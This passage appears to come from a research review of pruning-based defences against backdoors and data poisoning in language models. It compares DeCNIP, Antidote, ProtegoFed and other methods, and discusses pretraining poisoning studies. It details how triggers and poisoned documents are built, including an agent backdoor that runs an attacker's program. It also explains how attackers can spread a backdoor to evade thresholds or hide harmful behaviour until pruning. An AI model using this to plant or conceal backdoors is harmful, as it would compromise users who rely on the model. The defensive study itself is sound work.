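The second stage compares activations. For every neuron, DeCNIP calculates an average over harmless questions and another over harmful questions without a trigger. The midpoint of these two averages is the neuron's normal activation, *N*. It then calculates the average *T* over harmful questions with the strings it found. A neuron counts as critical to the backdoor if it meets either of these conditions:

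- *N* > 0, *T* > 0, *T* − *N* > *η* and (*T* − *N*) / *N* > *λ*
- *N* × *T* < 0 and |*T* − *N*| > *η*

The first condition picks out neurons that the trigger makes much more active, in both absolute and relative terms. The second picks out neurons whose activation changes sign. For Llama 2, *η* was 1 and *λ* was 0.25. The table applies these values to four invented neurons.

| Neuron | *N* | *T* | *T* − *N* | Relative change | Selected? |
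|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 50% | Yes |
| B | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 20% | No, the relative rise is too small |
| C | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Changes sign | Yes |
| D | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −83% | No, the activation falls |

Neuron D changes more than A or C, but the rule ignores it because the trigger makes it less active. If a backdoor works by silencing neurons that would normally lead to a refusal, DeCNIP will miss those neurons unless their activations turn negative.

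DeCNIP applies only to the MLPs, not the attention heads. Each MLP in these models has three tables of weights. Two process the input in parallel, and the MLP applies an activation function to one of the results before multiplying it by the other. The third converts the product back into the form the next layer expects. DeCNIP treats each output of each table as a neuron. For the table followed by the activation function, it uses only the first condition, because that function largely suppresses negative values.

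Finally, DeCNIP multiplies the weights of each selected neuron by a damping factor *α* between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 would be ordinary pruning. A factor of 0.1 reduces neuron A's activation on triggered questions from 4.5 to 0.45, but also reduces its normal activation from 3.0 to 0.3. The method therefore works well only if the model can answer ordinary questions without most of these neurons' contribution.

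### DeCNIP against other defences

The designers tested DeCNIP on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model four backdoors, one at a time, and asked it 712 harmful questions. An attack counted as successful only if one program classified the answer as unsafe and another classified it as following the instruction. The table gives the average success rate over the four backdoors. The last column gives the average share of problems in HumanEval, a programming test, solved at the first attempt.

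| Defence | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 | Mean | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 81.1% | 30.0% | 67.9% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 52% |
| Generic pruning (Wanda) | 20.9% | 37.0% | 25.6% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27% |
| PURE | 20.9% | 58.9% | 14.4% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 31.8% | 11% |
| Gradient head pruning | 28.0% | 50.1% | 13.4% | 31.0% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 16% |
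| CROW | 52.4% | 56.9% | 17.6% | 48.8% | 47.3% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 54.1% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 22.6% | 32% |
| DeCNIP | 9.4% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 51% |

DeCNIP altered between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons, depending on the model and the backdoor. On the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, it reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%, but the paper gives no figures for its effect on that model's other abilities.

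The three older pruning methods roughly halved the success rate, partly by damaging the model. Generic pruning cut Llama 3.1's HumanEval score from 49% to 2%. A model in that state may fail to give a usable answer to a harmful question, which counts as a successful defence. PURE and gradient pruning did even more damage. Both lowered the average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, from 7.6 to about 3.8.

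That is partly because the defences were built for classifiers. PURE and the gradient method of Chapagain and colleagues use classification accuracy to decide when to stop removing heads, and open-ended writing has no equivalent measure. The DeCNIP paper tests its own adaptations of both methods, so the results may reflect those adaptations more than where backdoors are in a generative model.

Safety fine-tuning was the strongest alternative to DeCNIP and outperformed it on Gemma 2. It nearly eliminated the backdoors in three of the five models, but they still worked more than half the time in both Llama models. It also cut Qwen 2.5's score on the HumanEval coding benchmark from 75% to 0.4%. On Qwen 3, it stopped the backdoors 97% of the time and lowered the HumanEval score only from 81% to 73%.

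The table reproduces the paper's averages, which contain some mistakes. DeCNIP's individual results for the four backdoors in Qwen 3 average 2.1%, but the paper's summary lists 0.01%. Correcting this and a smaller error for Llama 3.1 raises DeCNIP's mean from 2.9% to about 3.4%, which doesn't change the ranking.

The designers report a mean of 2.9% for the strings that DeCNIP found and 2.5% for the original triggers. A more important ambiguity is whether, in the second case, they had repaired the model using the found strings or the original triggers. If they used the found strings, the method can disable a trigger it has never seen. If they used the original triggers, the 2.5% shows only what a defender who already knew them could do.

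These results suggest that pruning methods built for compression or for classifiers work poorly on generative models, and that a search aimed at the backdoor works much better. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because DeCNIP's designers ran all the defences, but the results in *BackdoorLLM* show no sign that they made their rivals look weak. In that benchmark's jailbreak tests, which used the same Llama 2 model and started from nearly the same undefended attack success rate, the rivals did worse than in DeCNIP's tests. The attack success rate after pruning was 85.7% in the benchmark and 20.9% in DeCNIP's tests. The corresponding figures were 85.6% and 52.4% for CROW, and 42.2% and 39.3% for CleanGen.

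The gap between the two studies' results for pruning is large, however. They used different questions and may have judged success differently. DeCNIP counts an attack as successful only if the answer follows the instruction, which favours any defence that leaves the model confused, because a damaged model that rambles about a harmful request would count as safe. Generic pruning may therefore be even weaker against jailbreak backdoors than DeCNIP's comparison suggests.

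### Deleting the neurons instead of damping them

The paper lists the damping factor as 0.01 in its settings but calls 0.1 the default when discussing that choice. The reported results match 0.1, and the difference matters a great deal. The table shows how lowering the factor affected three models that had a backdoor with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI".

| Model | Measure | *α* = 1 (no change) | *α* = 0.1 | *α* = 0.01 | *α* = 0 (deleted) |
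|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Attack success | 86.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | HumanEval | 48.9% | 47.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3 | Attack success | 78.5% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | HumanEval | 81.0% | 79.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 | Attack success | 26.5% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 | HumanEval | 60.4% | 57.4% | 12.7% | 1.6% |

Deleting the neurons that DeCNIP selects, about 0.1% of the total, destroyed all three models' ability to write code. This is strong evidence against the idea that the backdoor and the ordinary task use separate neurons, at least for the neurons that this rule picks out. DeCNIP succeeds because it turns shared neurons down enough that the backdoor fails but the ordinary task still works, so the version that works is not strictly pruning, despite its name.

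This may be partly due to the selection rule. An absolute threshold favours neurons with large activations, and such neurons are likely to matter for many tasks. A different rule might find a set of neurons that the model could do without entirely, as the search in *SafeSeek* did for most of its backdoors, although that search used the real trigger.

The small share of neurons selected is also weaker evidence of concentration than it seems, because the designers chose *η* and *λ* separately for each model to keep that share within what they considered a reasonable range. The method was always going to select few neurons, as was the rule that flags neurons more than three standard deviations above average. The informative result is that damping so few neurons was enough to stop the backdoor.

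### What the defender needs to know

The search also depends on the original trigger, which a real defender may not have. DeCNIP saves a string only if its success rate is at least 90% of the original trigger's. A defender without the trigger could choose a fixed threshold instead, but an attack that works 30% of the time, as on Gemma 2, needs a much lower threshold than one that works 80% of the time. The paper doesn't test how much the choice of threshold matters.

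More fundamentally, the defender must guess what the backdoor does. DeCNIP searches for strings that make a model answer harmful questions, so it would find a trigger that makes the model recommend SSLv3 or praise a politician only by chance. Running a separate search for every kind of bad behaviour would require a list of those behaviours and a program that can recognise each one, and an attacker could still evade the searches by choosing a behaviour that isn't on the list.

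Even for jailbreaking, a string that works need not have anything to do with the backdoor. DeCNIP adapts its search from GCG, a method for finding strings that make models with no backdoor comply with harmful requests. Running DeCNIP on clean models would show how often it finds such strings there, but its designers didn't do so. The neurons it damps could be ones the model uses generally to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which would explain why deleting them does so much harm. Damping them might then block many kinds of jailbreak, which would be useful, but it would be little evidence of where the poisoning is.

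The experiments also made the search easier by taking the 50 harmful questions from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 that the designers had also used to plant at least two of the four backdoors. The repair did generalise to the final test, which used questions from other collections, but a defender would not normally have access to the attacker's source of examples.

Only two of the four backdoors clearly came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. DeCNIP stopped both in most models. Its worst result against these two was on Llama 2, where one still worked 15% of the time. The third was made with JailbreakEdit, which writes the backdoor directly into the weights. The description of the fourth is inconsistent, since parts of the paper call it BadEdit, which also edits weights, and other parts call it BadNet, which poisons data.

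The DeCNIP experiments don't include an attacker who expects the defence. Such an attacker could penalise large differences in activation while planting the backdoor, spreading it over many neurons that each stay below the threshold *η*. Grond uses a similar idea against defences for image classifiers.

### Harmful fine-tuning without a trigger

Some poisoning of language models needs no trigger. A company may let customers fine-tune its model on their own data, and a few examples of helpful answers to dangerous questions can be enough to undo the model's safety training. The model then complies with harmful requests from anyone. Antidote, a method by Tiansheng Huang and co-authors, applies pruning to this problem.

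Antidote prunes the model after fine-tuning. The defender runs a set of harmful examples through the model and scores each weight as Wanda does, by its size and the size of its input. The defender then removes the small share of weights that score highest on the harmful text, whereas Wanda removes those that score lowest on ordinary text. The defender needs to know what kind of harm to look for, but not which fine-tuning examples were harmful or how the customer trained the model.

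As with flipped labels, deleting weights can remove what the poisoning added but can't restore what it overwrote. Suppose the model's original weights gave a harmful request a score of 3 in favour of refusing. If fine-tuning leaves those weights intact and adds new ones that contribute 5 in favour of complying, deleting the new weights brings the refusal back. But if fine-tuning changes the original weights so that they contribute −2, deleting them leaves a score of 0. The model then has no tendency to comply or to refuse, and only further training can restore the tendency to refuse.

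## How closely the tests match real poisoning of large language models

Most of the backdoors that researchers have tried to prune from generative language models came from a short round of fine-tuning, and a few from direct edits to the weights. These tests resemble attacks in which someone uploads a tampered model or adds poisoned examples to a small dataset. An attacker without that access could still publish poisoned text on the web for a developer to collect for pretraining.

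### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text such an attacker would need. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes a huge amount of text for a large model.

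The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens of text per weight, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The datasets contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random places. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

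The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the perplexity of the models' text rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But the number of poisoned examples needed may not always be constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

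### A small share of the data can change most of the weights

A tiny share of poisoned data does not imply a tiny share of poisoned weights. In its simplest form, a training step changes the weight between input *j* and output *i* of a layer by

change = −*η* × *e*ᵢ × *x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the value of the input, *e*ᵢ is the effect of the output on the error, and *η* is the step size. Suppose a poisoned token produces inputs of 2, −1 and 0.5 and error effects of 0.4 and −0.2, and *η* is 0.1. The three weights into the first output change by −0.08, 0.04 and −0.02, and those into the second by 0.04, −0.02 and 0.01. One token has changed all six weights. In a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it could change all 16.8 million.

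However, 4,096 inputs and 4,096 error effects determine all 16.8 million of those changes, so poisoning could be concentrated in a direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights, rather than in a few weights. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that different backdoor attacks shift a model's weights in similar directions. Their defence plants backdoors in other copies of the base model, combines the resulting changes into a typical pattern, and weakens whatever matches that pattern in the suspect model's upper layers. They report attack success rates below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in ordinary performance.

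The near-constant number of poisoned documents doesn't show how many weights the backdoor uses either. If a backdoor needed the same number of weights in every model, its share of the weights would be about 22 times smaller in the 13-billion-weight model than in the 600-million-weight one. If it spread across the full width of each layer, its share could stay the same. Souly and colleagues measured the models' output, and their results fit both possibilities.

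The fine-tuned backdoors in *Backdoor Attribution* came from about 100 poisoned examples, not far from the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. But those examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, about 60,000 times the poisoned share for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The poisoning rate affected how well pruning worked in tests on image classifiers, so this difference may matter for pruning even if it hardly matters for planting the backdoor.

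### Surviving the rest of training

After pretraining, developers post-train a model to turn it into an assistant or an agent. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive post-training. If post-training always removed such backdoors, pruning them afterwards would be unnecessary.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that survived later training on clean data. They trained versions of Qwen 3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and the backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The most effective poisoned documents stated this rule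 as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix, without ever showing an agent following it.

After post-training, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. These rates aren't comparable with those in most pruning experiments, because an attack with only an 8% chance of working on each independent attempt would work at least once in 32 attempts 93% of the time. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command.

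The attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. It still worked occasionally on the largest model when Hu and colleagues cut the poisoning rate to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

The backdoor rarely worked until post-training had taught the model the format of an agent's conversations. Anyone who pruned the model before post-training would have had trouble telling whether the backdoor was gone, even if they knew the trigger.

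Larger models can retain less of the poison after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack without a trigger, in which messages added to public discussions make a model prefer one of two entities. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million weights chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning reduced this to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% of the effect remained. Perhaps fine-tuning removes a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger because ordinary fine-tuning data offer many chances to correct the preference but don't contain the trigger.

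### Removing a backdoor planted in pretraining

The Gaperon experiments come close to pruning a backdoor of this kind. Lasnier and colleagues disabled attention heads, and Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the model's internal state at one position in the text. A full test of pruning would delete weights permanently and then measure both the backdoor and the model's other abilities, which neither experiment did. Lasnier and colleagues warn that naively removing the heads could damage general abilities.

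The overlap between trigger heads and ordinary language heads might mean that a backdoor planted in pretraining is more likely to rely on parts the model needs anyway than one planted in fine-tuning. But it could also result from what this backdoor does, since switching to French requires parts that can produce French. Planting the same backdoor once in pretraining and once in fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

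Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, removed backdoors by further training instead. They used six models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. The backdoors made a model switch language, change its tone, write in capitals or lower case, or repeat a fixed sentence. To remove one, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and nothing else changed, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger.

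Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model, training against either of the language backdoors from pretraining also removed the other and weakened a lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later. In Llama 3.1, the same training without any triggers had no effect, so forgetting alone does not explain the suppression. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others.

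Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an unknown one, without having to find the attacker's trigger or the weights it uses. However, all the triggers they added were sequences of three unusual words, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that kind of sequence. A file path like the one Hu and colleagues used might still work as a trigger.

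### Fixed phrases and damaged models

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a few hundred of the models they backdoored for *ToxScreen* and criticise the methods that they and others use. One criticism is that cheap fine-tuning changed more than the models' response to the trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed from those of cleanly fine-tuned models by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Many models also became easy to jailbreak with words unrelated to the trigger. They argue that a developer would be unlikely to release such a model, so testing a defence on it does not show whether the defence works on backdoored models that a developer would release.

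They also criticise the use of triggers that consist of one specific phrase. Models are getting better at recognising the situation they are in, so an attacker could make a backdoor activate in a particular situation instead. The file paths that trigger the backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues are closer to this, because they appear in the victim's own request, but they still share a recognisable word.

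Even the simple triggers were hard to find reliably. In the full paper, Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger on each model and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. In one model where it came first, 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so its rank did little to set it apart.

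Searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one and produced general jailbreaks instead. DeCNIP's similar search may have the same problem. Hughes and colleagues also found some evidence that triggers and jailbreaks work differently inside the model. Planted triggers largely disconnected the model's refusals from the weights that normally control them, while most jailbreaks did this to a lesser extent. In the forum post, a search based on this difference found the trigger 42% of the time.

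Hughes and colleagues also pruned the models. Removing half the attention heads cut the average success of the backdoors against refusal from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers cut it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to between 43% and 45%, about three-quarters of their original level. They take this as a sign that the backdoor was more concentrated than the model's general knowledge. But guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the models had lost around 40% of their advantage over guessing, and the difference between the loss of the backdoors and the loss of general knowledge is smaller than it looks. The backdoors were also weak on average before pruning.

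For backdoors that made answers negative, the same amount of pruning cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to about 44%. After 90% pruning, MMLU accuracy was at chance, yet the measured success rate of these backdoors rose to between 61% and 81%. The language model used to judge the answers may have scored broken text as negative, or the backdoors may really have survived after the pruned model lost its other abilities.

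An attacker can try to make a backdoor harder to notice by avoiding the side effects, but this can also make it harder to plant. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to respond to the trigger while keeping their internal activity on clean inputs close to the original model's. This worked for negative answers in smaller models, with an average success rate of about 68%, but it mostly failed for refusals and ruined an 8-billion-weight model.

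### Language models that several organisations train together

The federated pruning experiments used image classifiers that the clients trained from scratch. In federated instruction tuning, several organisations instead fine-tune an existing language model to follow instructions, without sharing their data. They usually train with LoRA, and the server averages only the small modules that LoRA adds.

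*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a threat in which honest clients collect data from dishonest people, as a company might when it gathers conversations from its users. Defences that look for a malicious client don't suit this case, because every client may hold poisoned examples. In tests where all the clients' data was equally poisoned, the shared model began to show the backdoor when about 2% of the examples were poisoned, and the effect was strong at around 10%.

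ProtegoFed filters the data before training:

1. Each client calculates how each of its examples would change the model.
2. It converts these changes into frequencies, which separate broad patterns from fine detail. A backdoor maps many different inputs to one output, which tends to produce a different pattern from ordinary examples.
3. It groups similar examples and sends the server a summary of its main group.
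4. The server compares the summaries, which helps clients whose own data are mostly poisoned.

An earlier filter that worked on one organisation's data did much worse when Zhao and colleagues split the data among ten clients. In one test, it found only 49% of the poisoned examples, and the attack still worked 86% of the time. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples on four datasets and reduced attack success almost to zero.

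This approach does not depend on where the poison ends up in the model. But it requires clients that follow the procedure, and it can't repair a model that has already learned a backdoor. Pruning could be used at that point, and the small LoRA modules would be a natural target. Chen and colleagues describe a defence called Obliviate that uses clean text to find suspicious dimensions in such modules, then resets them. A server could in principle do the same to the jointly trained module, but it would need trustworthy text, and the image experiments showed how attackers among the clients can interfere with that. Those experiments can't show how well pruning would work on a language model whose original weights never changed.

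### Pruning that switches a hidden behaviour on

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that pruning a model from an untrusted source as a precaution can trigger harmful behavior. An attacker who controls the model before its release can prepare it to look harmless until a user prunes it.

The attack works because common pruning methods rate largely the same weights as least important. The attacker puts the harmful behaviour in weights that pruning will probably keep, and hides it with an opposing effect in weights that pruning will probably remove. Suppose the first group contributes 3 in favour of complying with a harmful request, and the second group has 100 weights that contribute −0.04 each. The total is −1, so the model refuses. Once the user prunes the second group, the total is 3 and the model complies.

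Before pruning, a version of Qwen 2.5 prepared for the attack complied with 9.3% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 7.7%. After Wanda removed half the weights, it complied with 93.0%. Removing only 20% had the same effect. The attack thus exploits the reasoning behind using Wanda as a defence.

The same 50% pruning also made the untampered Qwen 2.5 less safe, raising its compliance rate from 7.7% to 22.0%. This supports the suspicion that generic pruning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse.

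Egashira and colleagues found no complete defence. Fine-tuning the pruned model on general instructions did not help. Adding examples of refusals brought the compliance rate close to zero within five training steps, but the user has to know which behaviour to correct. A user who prunes an untrusted model should at least repeat the safety tests afterwards, since this attack would not show up in tests on the original.

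The attacker must control the weights, so the attack provides little evidence about which weights ordinary data poisoning affects. The attacker must also predict which weights the user will remove. Egashira and colleagues targeted three general compression methods, and a defence that chooses which weights to remove by their response to a suspected trigger would be harder to predict.

### Pruning in deployed systems

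Pruning is already available in software that companies use to run language models. Egashira and colleagues chose their three pruning methods because vLLM, a popular program of this kind, supports them. But users apply these methods to save memory, and the methods have performed poorly as defences in laboratory tests.

Chen and colleagues mention TrojAI Detect and CalypsoAI as examples of commercial services that assess the risks of AI models, attack them to find weaknesses and scan them for safety problems. They propose a further service that would repair suspect models. They consider older methods such as Fine-Pruning and PURE poorly suited to this service because those methods need clean data from the task the model will perform. A company that checks general-purpose models for many customers may not have such data.

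Neither the compression tools nor the scanning services are evidence that a company has pruned a deployed model to remove poisoning.
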